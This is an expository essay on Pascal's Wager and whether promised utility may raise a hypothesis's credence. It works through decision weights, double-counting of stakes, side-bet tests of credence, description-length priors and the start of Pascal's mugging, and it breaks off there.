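# Pascal's Wager as an argument form: may a hypothesis gain credence from the utility it promises?

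## Pascal's Wager and the three places where utility can enter

Pascal's Wager is an argument for believing in God, or at least for trying to, based on what a believer stands to gain rather than on evidence that God exists. The French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal made it in his *Pensées*, notes published after he died in 1662. He compared the question to a game of heads or tails played at an infinite distance, and argued that a sensible gambler would bet on God. The passage is short, unfinished and in places hard to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* lists forerunners from Plato to the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali, but Pascal added arithmetic, weighing prizes by the chances of winning them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the result "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory", the theory of how to choose when the outcome is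 uncertain.

Few people dispute that a large enough prize can justify a bet that is unlikely to win. It is much less clear whether a large prize can also make it reasonable to think the bet is more likely to win than it first seemed.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is how probable someone takes a claim to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In a month when it rains one day in five, a commuter's credence in rain is 0.2 before she looks out of the window. This credence is also her prior, because she holds it before counting the evidence she is about to get.

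She then looks out and sees dark clouds. Suppose that dark clouds appear on 80 per cent of rainy mornings and on 20 per cent of dry ones. They are four times as probable if rain is coming as if it is not, and this factor of four is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, combines it with the prior:

P(rain | clouds) = P(clouds | rain) × P(rain) / P(clouds) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

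Her credence in rain rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The rule has no slot for how much she would mind getting wet.

Utility comes in when she decides whether to carry the umbrella. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person choosing. The zero and the unit are conventions, like those of a temperature scale, so she could multiply all her utilities by ten and still make the same choices. Suppose carrying the umbrella is a nuisance with a utility of −3 whatever the weather, and getting soaked has a utility of −10.

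| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | −3 | −3 |
| Leave it at home | −10 | 0 |

To get the expected utility of an act, she multiplies its utility in each case by her credence in that case and adds up the results. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson describe expected utility theory as the standard approach to decisions. It requires the act with the highest expected utility. Before she sees the clouds, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, which is higher than the −3 for taking it, so she leaves it. After she sees them, leaving it has an expected utility of −5, so she takes it.

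If, before she looks outside, she is wearing a new suit that rain would ruin, getting soaked has a utility of −40 instead of −10. With a credence in rain of 0.2, leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of −8. The suit is therefore a good reason to take the umbrella, even though it gives her no reason to raise her credence in rain.

### Pascal's versions of the argument

"Reason can decide nothing here", Pascal writes of God's existence. But everyone has to live either as if God exists or as if he doesn't, so, he argues, no one can decline to bet. He then gives several arguments in quick succession.

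The earliest version of the argument needs no credences. Pascal writes, "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." If God exists, the believer does far better than the unbeliever, and if God does not exist, the two do equally well. Decision theorists call this dominance. Speaks (2014), in *Pascal's wager*, illustrates it with a coin toss. Calling heads wins $10 if the coin lands heads and $5 if it lands tails, while calling tails wins $2 and $5 respectively. Heads is the better call even if you don't know whether the coin is fair. But the claim that a losing bettor loses nothing is doubtful. Pascal has an imaginary opponent reply at once that "I may perhaps wager too much", and the opponent has a point, since a devout person gives up time and pleasures that an unbeliever keeps.

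Pascal then argues from expectation, supposing an even chance that God exists and treating the gambler's own life as the stake. An even chance of two lives is worth ½ × 2 = 1 life, exactly the stake, and one "might still wager". An even chance of three lives is worth one and a half, so refusing would be imprudent. Since the prize is an eternity of happy life, the case for betting is stronger still. Hacking thought the even chance "a monstrous premiss", and it is certainly weak. Two possible outcomes need not be equally likely, as with a lottery ticket that either wins or loses. Some of Pascal's readers also thought the probability of God's existence was much lower than one half.

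The third version, usually the one called Pascal's Wager, drops the assumption of an even chance. Pascal noticed that with an infinite prize the exact probability doesn't matter, provided there is "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss", so any positive credence is enough, however small.

Pascal closes by adding that the believer will also become honest, humble and generous, and so will "gain in this life". If that is right, belief benefits the believer even if God does not exist, so believing is hardly a gamble.

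### Hájek's three premises

The philosopher Alan Hájek has given the third version its usual modern form. As Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, reconstructs it, the argument has three premises:

1. Rationality requires a positive credence that God exists.
2. The utilities are those in the table below, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers.
3. Rationality requires the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

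| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is the credence that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite utilities, wagering for God has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁, which is infinite for any p above zero. Wagering against God has an expected utility of p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. Therefore one should wager for God.

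Critics have attacked every step of this argument. A strict atheist may hold a credence of exactly 0 in God's existence, and someone who takes Pascal's remarks about ignorance at face value may decline to assign a credence at all. Other gods could promise the same infinite reward (the many-gods objection). Infinite utility also makes expected-utility calculations behave oddly, and Hájek himself thinks the argument is invalid for that reason.

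The reasoning does not need an infinite reward, though. Suppose that, compared with the alternative, a devout life loses 1 unit of utility if there is no God and gains V units if there is. V is the stakes, the difference in utility between the two acts if the hypothesis is true. If p is the credence that God exists, wagering has the higher expected utility whenever p × V is greater than 1 − p. At a credence of 0.01 the stakes must exceed 99, and at 0.001 they must exceed 999. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal's audience is finite, so some member of it has the smallest positive credence, and even that person would wager for a large enough finite prize.

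Once the prize is a fixed finite number, however, the credence matters again. With stakes of 500, raising the credence from 0.001 to 0.5 turns a bad bet into a good one, whereas the same increase would make no difference if the prize were infinite. Anyone who wants the bet to come out well now has a motive to raise the credence, which Pascal never had.

### What the argument leaves alone

Pascal's calculation leaves p, the reader's credence that God exists, unchanged. A reader who begins with a credence of 0.01 and accepts every step ends with a credence of 0.01 and a reason to wager. Premise 1 does rule out a credence of zero, but not because of the size of the reward. Hájek suggests defending the premise on the grounds that a rational person should not be dogmatic about anything that could be true, and he quotes the advice to "keep the mind open, or at least ajar".

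Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's Wager Revisited*, distinguishes epistemic from prudential reasons. An epistemic reason for a claim is a reason to think it true or likely, while a prudential reason is a reason to think that believing it would be beneficial. The older arguments for God's existence, such as the cosmological argument, offer epistemic reasons, and the Wager offers a prudential one. Voltaire later objected, correctly, that an interest in believing something is no proof that it is so, but Pascal had not said otherwise. When Pascal's imaginary opponent asks whether there is "no means of seeing the faces of the cards", Pascal points to "Scripture and the rest", evidence that he keeps out of the Wager itself.

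### Three places for the promise

Without the theology, the general form of Pascal's Wager is that an improbable hypothesis deserves weight because it promises or threatens a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an argument for banning recombinant DNA research if there were "even the smallest possibility" that it would create a bacterium against which people had no defence. Hájek and Jackson find similar reasoning in debates about nuclear policy, abortion and the use of antibiotics.

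"Deserves weight" can mean that the promised utility should count in choosing an act, that it should raise one's credence in the hypothesis, or that it gives one a reason to adopt the belief.

The commuter counts utility in choosing an act when she takes the umbrella to protect her suit, and Pascal does the same in his calculation. This is ordinary decision theory, and it is also why people insure houses that they do not expect to burn down. How to choose when the credence is minute and the payoff enormous raises hard questions, but they concern what to do at a given credence, and no answer to them makes the fire or the rain more likely.

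Utility could instead change the credence itself. The commuter would then look at her suit and conclude that rain was more probable than she had thought. People have proposed rules of this kind, although such reasoning sounds like a mistake. *Occam alternatives*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, includes in a list of possible priors one called "Pascal's Goldpan", which makes the probability of a hypothesis proportional to the expected utility of believing it. A commenter imagines a paperclip-making machine that gives credences of 0.7 and 0.3 to two theories because they promise 700 and 300 paperclips a second.

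Paul Bartha's 2012 model, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a related but more careful proposal. In it, someone chooses among many possible gods over a series of rounds. In each round the chooser works out how good a bet each god looks, then revises the credences in proportion. Bartha counts an assignment of credences as worthy of choice only if it is an equilibrium of this process. The attractiveness of a bet on a god in one round therefore affects that god's probability in the next, a step that Hájek's three premises don't include.

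A side bet can show whether the suit has changed the commuter's credence or only her choice. Suppose she is offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If only her choice has changed, the ticket is still worth 20 cents to her. If her credence has risen to 0.5, she will pay up to 50 cents, and at that price she will lose an average of 30 cents a ticket in a month when it rains one day in five. That would be inflation, which means raising a credence because of the stakes when the stakes are not evidence for the hypothesis. The size of a promise can sometimes be evidence for or against the hypothesis, and then Bayes' rule applies as usual. The disputed question is whether a prior may depend on utility before any evidence comes in.

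The third place utility can enter is in the reasons for adopting a belief. The commuter can admit that her evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in rain and still see an advantage in being convinced that it will rain, because she would then remember the umbrella. Jackson, in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, gives the example of believing oneself smarter than average. The belief raises one's self-esteem, which is a practical reason to hold it even if no evidence supports it. Jordan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God*, separates benefits that come only if the belief is true, such as salvation, from benefits that come from believing whether or not the belief is true, such as self-esteem.

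Which of these Pascal intended depends on what it means to wager. Jackson distinguishes wagering by believing from wagering by acting as if God exists. If wagering is acting, the argument falls within ordinary decision theory. If it is believing, then utility is a reason for belief. Pascal advises the reader who cannot believe to take holy water and have masses said, which suggests that he ultimately wanted the reader to believe.

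Philosophers disagree about whether such a reason can be a good one. W. K. Clifford held in 1877 that believing anything on insufficient evidence is always wrong. William James replied that a person may let the will decide when the evidence cannot settle a question and the choice is forced. Jackson partly sides with James, arguing that someone whose evidence rationally permits both belief and agnosticism is not obviously irrational to settle on belief for practical reasons. That defence covers only people whose evidence permits both attitudes. It does not help someone who starts with a credence of 0.01 and thinks the evidence supports exactly that.

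## Separating a hypothesis's probability from its weight in a decision

A person can plan for an improbable hypothesis without thinking it more probable. To keep the stakes from affecting her credences, she can write the credences in one column and the stakes in another, then multiply each credence by its stake once. The product is the hypothesis's decision weight, which is how much it counts in a particular choice.

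Suppose a ship has broken down far from any help. The crew's credence is 0.9 that it is beyond repair and 0.1 that it is repairable. Attempting a repair has a disutility of 1 and yields 100 units of utility if the ship is repairable. Writing farewell letters has a disutility of 0.5 and yields 1 unit if the ship is beyond repair, but nothing if it is repairable, since the crew will get home. The crew has time for both.

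The stakes of attempting the repair are therefore 100 − 1 = 99 if the ship is repairable and −1 if it is not. The stakes of writing the letters are −0.5 if the ship is repairable and 0.5 if it is not.

| | Credence | Stakes of the repair | Decision weight | Stakes of the letters | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable | 0.1 | 99 | 9.9 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Beyond repair | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
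| Total | 1 | | 9.0 | | 0.40 |

Both totals are positive, so the crew should do both. A decision weight depends on the choice as well as the hypothesis. "Beyond repair" has little effect on the crew's decision about the repair, but it determines their decision about the letters.

Someone who assumes that the ship is repairable will skip the letters and give up 0.4 units of expected utility, while someone who assumes that it is beyond repair will skip the repair and give up 9. Assuming the best loses less here, which may be why it looks like good sense. But the loss is small only because the letters are worth so little. If they contained a warning that would save the next ship, and were worth 100, the optimist would give up 89.5.

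The example adapts one in *Occam alternatives*, which draws on the television series *Stargate SG-1*. In the series the scientist, Carter, often works out that the crew is doomed and prepares for a good death, while their leader, O'Neill, ignores her and tries whatever might get them rescued. The author preferred O'Neill's approach and used it to illustrate a prior that favours useful hypotheses. One commenter replied that O'Neill needs no special prior. He only has to multiply the probability that a hypothesis is true by the probability of rescue if it is true, and choose the action that scores best. That seems right, though a calculation that counts only rescue will never favour preparing for death, for example by writing letters. Another commenter pointed out that O'Neill is right far more often in the series than he would be in life, because its main characters have to survive.

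Two columns also make it easier to see which part of a dispute is about how the world is and which part is about what people care about. Cold Takes' *Bayesian Mindset* gives this as one of the attractions of reasoning with explicit probabilities and values. If two crew members disagree about the letters, one may think the ship is more likely to be repairable, or may just care less about letters. Inspecting the engine could settle a disagreement about whether the ship can be repaired, but not one about how much letters matter.

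### Hypotheses that drop out of a choice

Now suppose the crew have time to check only the fuel pump or the wiring. Their credence is 0.07 that the ship has a repairable fault in the pump, 0.03 that it has one in the wiring, and 0.9 that it is beyond repair. Finding the fault is worth 100, and the two checks take the same time and effort. If the ship is beyond repair, it makes no difference which they check. That hypothesis therefore has zero stakes and a decision weight of 0.9 × 0 = 0, and its weight would still be zero if its credence were 0.999.

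For any two acts A and B, the difference in expected utility is a sum over the hypotheses h:

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ P(h) × [U(A, h) − U(B, h)]

When the bracket is zero for some hypothesis, its term is also zero, but P(h) doesn't change. The crew can ignore "beyond repair" when choosing between the pump and the wiring, while still thinking that hypothesis 90 per cent likely.

They could also get the right answer by assuming that the ship is repairable. Their credences in the two faults would then rise to 0.7 and 0.3, and checking the pump would still be the better choice. But they would overestimate the value of the check. Ignoring the resources it uses, checking the pump has an expected value of 7, but assuming that the ship is repairable raises this to 70. If the check used heating fuel worth 20, a crew that had forgotten the assumption would go ahead despite an expected loss of 13.

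Few hypotheses have stakes of exactly zero, but one that implies a hopeless situation comes close. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why. Its security expert, Coral, holds that effort tends to multiply the odds of success, while a hopeful investor called Amber expects it to add percentage points. If the odds are a million to one against, advice that makes success five times as likely raises the chance from 0.0001 per cent to 0.0005 per cent. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15 per cent chance to about 47 per cent. Someone who is unsure which situation she is in has far more at stake if her chance is 15 per cent, even if she thinks the hopeless situation more likely.

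Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, applies the same reasoning to moral theories. He argues that anyone deciding which theory to act on should consider each theory's probability and its disparity. A theory's disparity is the gap, according to that theory, between the value of the best option and the average value of the others. With only two options, it is the difference in value between them. Nihilism, on which no act is better than any other, has a disparity of zero, and Ross concludes that we should reject it as a basis for action whatever its probability. Someone who accepts this conclusion may still think nihilism is probably true.

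It isn't obvious that nihilism contributes zero, though. If nothing has any value, the difference in value between two acts may be undefined, and a sum with an undefined term is itself undefined, however small the credence in nihilism.

People can also be too quick to say that a hypothesis has no stakes. Some defenders of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants, argue that nothing matters if realism is false, so we may as well act as if it is true. Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* replies that what happens in the world can still matter to us if realism is false, and that most people who reject realism think so. If that is right, the hypothesis that realism is false has stakes and belongs in the calculation. In *Against the normative realist's wager*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is doubtful even about assuming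 that nihilism is false, and asks people who make such wagers to consider, using numbers, which bets they would actually accept.

### Counting the stakes twice

Decision weights are easy to mistake for credences, especially when converted to percentages. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a flood barrier. The barrier would prevent $1 million of damage if the next flood is small, $2 million if it is medium and $10 million if it is large. For simplicity, utility is measured in millions of dollars.

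| Next flood | Credence | Stakes | Credence × stakes | Share of the total | Share after multiplying by the stakes again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 27% | 5% |
| Medium | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 27% | 10% |
| Large | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 45% | 85% |

The fifth column correctly shows where the barrier's benefit comes from. A large flood accounts for 45 per cent of it, so the engineers should make sure the barrier would hold in one. But the chance of a large flood is still 10 per cent.

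The mistake is to read the 45 per cent as a probability and multiply by the stakes again. That would raise the figure for the large flood to 85 per cent, and a third multiplication would raise it to 97 per cent. With enough repetitions, the figure for the hypothesis with the highest stakes would approach 100 per cent, as long as its credence started above zero.

The barrier prevents expected damage of $2.2 million (0.6 + 0.6 + 1.0). If the council uses the shares in the fifth column as probabilities, it will calculate about $5.4 million instead and approve a $4 million barrier that it should have turned down.

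Two people can count the same damage twice even if both act honestly and reasonably. An adviser worried about large floods might report 45 per cent as "the figure to plan with", and a treasurer who doesn't know how the adviser reached it might then multiply it by the damage, which the figure already takes into account.

A prior proportional to utility also counts utility twice, which may or may not be an error. *Occam alternatives* tries to write such a prior as a formula. It starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which gives more credence to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. It then replaces program length with the reward the agent could expect if each hypothesis were true. The agent would choose its actions to maximise expected reward, using credences that expected reward had already raised. *Occam alternatives* calls this "definitely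 double-counting" but leaves open whether it is a problem.

*Forecasting the way I think about it*, a post by a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, warns of a related mistake that some forecasters make. They picture the most likely world and report how probable an event is in that world, instead of how probable it is overall. A forecaster who does this will not get the best log score, which is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. A crew member who reported certainty that the ship was repairable, because otherwise there was nothing to plan for, would expect to score minus infinity nine times in ten.

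### Weighting by impact or conditioning on it

Conditioning on impact means assuming that one is in a situation where one's efforts matter, and planning only for that situation. The alternative, weighting by impact, means considering every hypothesis and giving each its decision weight.

An election candidate thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she is safely ahead, a 15 per cent chance that the race is close and an 80 per cent chance that she is well behind. Canvassing adds 20 percentage points to her chance of winning if the race is close, 2 if she is well behind and nothing if she is safely ahead.

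If the candidate conditions on impact, she will assume that the race is close and send her volunteers to get her own supporters to the polls. If she instead weights what canvassing can do in each case by that case's probability, the close race contributes 0.15 × 20 = 3 points and being well behind contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. About a third of what canvassing can do for her therefore lies in the case where she is well behind. In that case she needs to win over her opponent's supporters, so some of the volunteers should probably be doing that.

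Weighting also accounts for the low probability that the race is close. Canvassing adds 4.6 points to the candidate's chance of winning, but if she assumes that the race is close, she will think it adds 20. This overestimate matters if she has other uses for the money or is considering withdrawing and backing an ally.

The candidate may also have sorted the cases wrongly. If she keeps considering the possibility that she is well behind, she might find something that would help in that case, such as a local issue both parties have neglected. Because she thinks that case so likely, even a modest improvement in her chances there would be worth a lot.

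The damage grows when people make such assumptions repeatedly. In MIRI's dialogue, Amber has invested in a company whose trading drones will almost certainly be insecure. After Coral explains how bad the prospects are, Amber suggests assuming that everything Coral has told her is false, since winning would require it to be. She admits that she says this whenever winning starts to look unlikely enough. Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, but calls doing it more than once "sheer madness". Amber doesn't keep count of her assumptions, but three independent ones, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, would leave her planning for a world with a probability of one in a thousand.

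Amber's reasoning rests on a real argument, that plans make no difference in worlds where she loses whatever she does. But the argument requires her to know which worlds those are. Coral answers that people usually plan better when they face how bad things are. If the ship's crew assume the pump is fine because they would be doomed otherwise, they will not check it.

Card players have a version of the idea that avoids most of this trouble. In the game *Magic: The Gathering*, an "out" is a card that would still give a losing player a chance to win if she drew it, or if her opponent failed to draw it. Playing to your outs means playing as if that will happen. A good player does this while knowing that she would lose in most of the ways the game could go. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a 2022 post by Jeffrey Ladish, recommends the same attitude to the risk that advanced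 AI will destroy humanity. Ladish distinguishes this attitude from believing that the out is likely.

In a card game this is good advice. If only the result matters, losing narrowly is no better than losing badly, so nothing is at stake when the player misses the card she needs, and she can ignore those cases when choosing a play. She also knows that two of the forty cards left in her deck would win, so she has a 5 per cent chance of drawing one next and can work out which play makes the best use of it. But she still has to consider the 5 per cent when deciding whether to concede and go to bed early.

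Outside games both conditions tend to fail. The ship's crew have letters to write, so what they do still matters in the cases where they die. They may not know their outs either. Commenters on the post stressed that something that looks like an out may not be one, and that the outs a person can think of may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who thought a reckless plan was the only way to win might find it reasonable, and by following it ruin several better chances she hadn't noticed. One commenter added that a player's best hope is sometimes that the next few turns will go less badly than she fears, in which case ordinary careful play is better than staking everything on one card. Ladish advises spending much of the time looking for outs, and not settling on an unlikely scheme and assuming it will work. That is sensible, but close to ordinary weighting, since it means keeping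 many possibilities open and asking how likely each one is.

### The side-bet test

When someone gives a probability for a high-stakes hypothesis, even she may find it hard to tell whether the number is a credence or a decision weight. A side bet like the commuter's ticket on rain can settle the question if the prize is fixed and unrelated to the stakes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone with a credence of q should generally be willing to pay $q × S for a bet that pays $S. The adviser who reported 45 per cent for a large flood can ask himself whether he would pay 45 cents, or only 10, for a ticket that pays $1 if one occurs.

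The crew's decision to attempt a repair, which prompted the question, is also a bet, with a stake of 1 and a return of 100 if the ship is repairable. But their willingness to make it shows only that their credence that the ship is repairable is above 0.01.

The odds you should accept on a bet match your credence only if the money at stake is worth the same whichever way the bet goes. Bradley and Leitgeb's *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* describes a case where it is not. Someone offers you an even bet that a fair coin has landed heads. If it landed tails, the money is real, but if it landed heads, a trickster has swapped all of it for perfect forgeries. You should refuse, because you can only lose real money or win fake money. Your credence in heads should still be one half, since the offer looks the same either way.

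How well a betting price measures credence also depends on the bettor's circumstances. A member of the ship's crew would pay almost a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the ship is repairable, whatever her credence, because if it isn't she will never need the money. The price an engineer at home with no friends aboard would pay is a much better measure of credence.

The same thing happens in less extreme cases. Suppose a homeowner has a credence of 0.1 that a flood will cut her wealth from $400,000 to $100,000, and that an extra dollar would be worth four times as much to her after the flood. She will then pay up to about 31 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a flood, because the ticket works as insurance, even though it is tiny compared with her wealth. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had argued that small bets avoid such distortions. Kadane and Winkler (1987),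 in *De Finetti’s Methods of Elicitation*, showed that they do so only if the bettor's fortune, apart from the bet itself, is independent of the event. If the homeowner were fully insured, a flood would not change her wealth, and she would pay up to 10 cents.

In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988), Kadane and Winkler compare lottery bets with two other methods of eliciting an expert's probability. If the expert values each extra dollar equally, all three methods recover her probability. If she does not, the lottery still works as long as she has no other stakes in the event, while the other two methods are accurate only as their payoffs shrink towards zero. Some philosophers doubt that any bet can completely isolate a credence, but a bet with a fixed prize comes close for events such as floods and engine failures when the bettor has no other stake in the outcome.

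A ticket on God's existence is harder to arrange, since no one could collect on it in this life. But a person can imagine that someone will reveal the answer tomorrow and pay the ticket holder a dollar if God exists. She can then ask how much she would pay for the ticket if she set aside everything else that depends on the answer.

If the flood adviser would pay only 10 cents for his ticket, then his 45 per cent was a decision weight, and the treasurer should not multiply it by the damage again. If he would pay 45 cents, then 45 per cent is his credence, and the council can ask what evidence raised it from 10 per cent. He might have new rainfall records, but if he can only point to how terrible a large flood would be, he needs to explain why that makes one more likely.

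## Setting the prior by description length, and checking that expected utility converges

Flood records can justify a prior for floods, but there are no comparable records for most hypotheses in arguments like Pascal's, such as the existence of a particular god. If the stakes are not to affect the prior, it should depend on a feature of the hypothesis unrelated to what the hypothesis promises. The best-developed proposal uses the length of the hypothesis's description.

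### Halving the prior for every bit

Ockham's razor is the advice to prefer simpler explanations, other things being equal. We can quantify this advice by writing each hypothesis as a computer program and giving a program of n bits (zeros and ones) a prior of 2⁻ⁿ. This rule, called the length penalty, halves the prior for each extra bit.

Suppose there are only four hypotheses, with programs 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their priors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. No program on this list is the beginning of another, and any list with that property has priors that add up to 1 or less. Without that property, the sum can exceed 1. If every string counted as a program, the priors would add up to infinity, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and each length would contribute a total of 1.

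Ray Solomonoff applied the idea to prediction in 1964. Picture a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin tosses as if they were a program. The Solomonoff prior of a string of observations x is roughly the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

A string therefore has a high prior if a short program prints it, and a higher one if many programs do. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the example of a long run of zeros. A two-line Python program can print zeros for ever, while printing ten zeros and then ones takes a counter and several more lines. After ten zeros, someone using this prior would expect another zero.

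Utility appears nowhere in the formula. A program that describes a rainy day is no shorter when the commuter is wearing her new suit.

Priors over infinitely many hypotheses have to decline eventually. At most ten hypotheses can each have a credence of 0.1 or more, and at most a million can each have 0.000001 or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. So all but finitely many must have tiny credences, and since there are only finitely many programs of any given length, very long programs must have very low priors. This justifies much less than the length penalty, though people sometimes offer it as a justification of Ockham's razor. It allows 500-bit programs to have more credence than 5-bit ones, as long as the priors eventually fall as programs get longer. It also doesn't require halving. Listing the hypotheses in order and giving the nth a prior of 1/(n(n + 1)) also makes the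 total 1, and these priors fall far more slowly.

The length penalty determines how much evidence a longer hypothesis needs to catch up with a shorter one. A hypothesis that takes 20 more bits to describe than its rival starts out 2²⁰ times less probable, so it needs a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to draw level. The commuter's dark clouds, with a likelihood ratio of 4, would offset two bits, and ten independent signs of the same strength would offset all twenty. Suppose a woman says she can foresee coin tosses, and this takes 20 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that she is guessing. If she calls 20 tosses correctly, the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after ten more correct calls the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of foresight over guessing. A trick coin would also explain her success, and it might take fewer bits to describe than foresight. A low prior of this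 kind is not dogmatic, because evidence gathered in an afternoon can overturn it.

### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language. Neth uses Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. "All emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue" in English, but the reverse is true in a language with a basic word for grue and none for green. Someone who used that language to set her priors might see a thousand green emeralds and expect the next to be blue. Neth calls the universal machines that correspond to such languages "gruesome".

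Defenders of the Solomonoff prior reply that the choice of language shifts priors by no more than a constant factor. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, every hypothesis needs at most 100 bits more on the first machine than on the second, so its prior is lower by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰. With enough data, the two machines' predictions almost surely converge.

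That is reassuring only to people with a lot of data. A 100-bit interpreter can change a prior by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and interpreters can be much longer than that. A town council that has to vote on its barrier this year can't wait for enough data to correct the difference.

The choice of description language can also hide a preference. Someone who wants a certain god to exist can design a language in which the one-bit program "0" describes a world where that god exists and rewards believers, which gives the hypothesis a prior of 1/2. She has applied the length penalty correctly, but if she chose the language because of the reward, the reward has still inflated her credence.

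*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how strongly the choice of universal machine can affect an agent's behaviour. It considers AIXI, the ideal agent that weights hypotheses by program length, with rewards between 0 and 1. It takes an arbitrary policy, however foolish, and describes a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it, an outcome the paper calls hell. With a suitable universal machine, the agent can start with a credence of about 0.99 in this world. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of less than 0.01, so the agent will follow the policy as long as doing so has a higher expected reward than that.

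More data won't help this agent. While it obeys, the hell world and the normal one produce exactly the same observations, so its credence in hell never changes. It learns to predict only the results of the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that building in some deliberate exploration can ease the problem. That would work in the normal world, but in the hell world the first experiment would put the agent in hell, and no later experiment would be worth making.

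Neth adds that no algorithm can calculate the Solomonoff prior, which is a difficulty for anyone who relies on the languages converging. Finding the shortest program for a string requires knowing whether any shorter program still running will ever print it, and in general there is no way to find out. The usual response is to approximate the prior, for example by stopping the search after a fixed time.

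However, every prior that a computer can calculate gives a probability of zero to some infinite sequence that a computer can produce. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 by building the sequence. At each step, a computer calculates which bit the prior makes more probable and writes down the other one. The prior never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so the probability of the whole sequence is zero.

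Two approximations can assign probability zero to different sequences, and the theorem that guarantees convergence then no longer applies. They may disagree forever, and shared evidence may even drive them further apart. Neth's dilemma is therefore a choice between a prior that nobody can use, for which the effect of the choice of language disappears as evidence accumulates, and a usable prior, for which that effect may never disappear. This seems right for any reasoner who has to calculate her credences.

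She therefore needs a reason for her choice of language other than what the hypothesis promises. It is sensible to choose the language before hearing the promise, and to describe the rival hypotheses in the same one. If someone proposes a special language in which a favoured hypothesis is short, she can add the length of that language's interpreter to the length of the hypothesis. The description of the god with the one-bit program then includes the bits needed to define the language in which that program is one bit long.

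### Pascal's mugging

Even with a fair language, a promise can grow faster than the length penalty lowers the prior. For most numbers, though, the two roughly cancel, because a hypothesis that promises a particular number of lives has to include that number. Writing down a number around a million takes about 20 bits if its digits have no pattern, and 20 bits divide the prior by about a million. The promise is a million times larger and the prior a million times smaller, so the decision weight hardly changes.

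It fails for huge numbers that have short descriptions. The computer scientist Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation produces such numbers by repeating operations. One arrow means exponentiation, two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, three arrows mean repeated use of the two-arrow operation, and so on.

| Notation | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3↑↑3 | 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ | 7,625,597,484,987 |
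| 3↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑(3↑↑3) | a tower of exponents more than 7.6 trillion threes high |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3) | what comes of applying three arrows to the number above |

Towers of exponents almost immediately become too large to write out in ordinary notation. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains that 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, which would fill a stack of paper a thousand feet high if written out, and that 10↑↑4 has far more digits than the universe has atoms.

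The article is about a contest to find the simple program that runs longest before stopping. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found a machine with six rules that runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, and Busy Beaver Challenge's *BB(6)* still listed it as the record holder in autumn 2026. Each rule covers two cases, and each case specifies one of 28 possible moves, so 58 bits can describe the whole machine. The length penalty for 58 bits divides a prior by about 3 × 10¹⁷, which is negligible compared with the number of steps.

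Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* presents Pascal's Wager as a robbery. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

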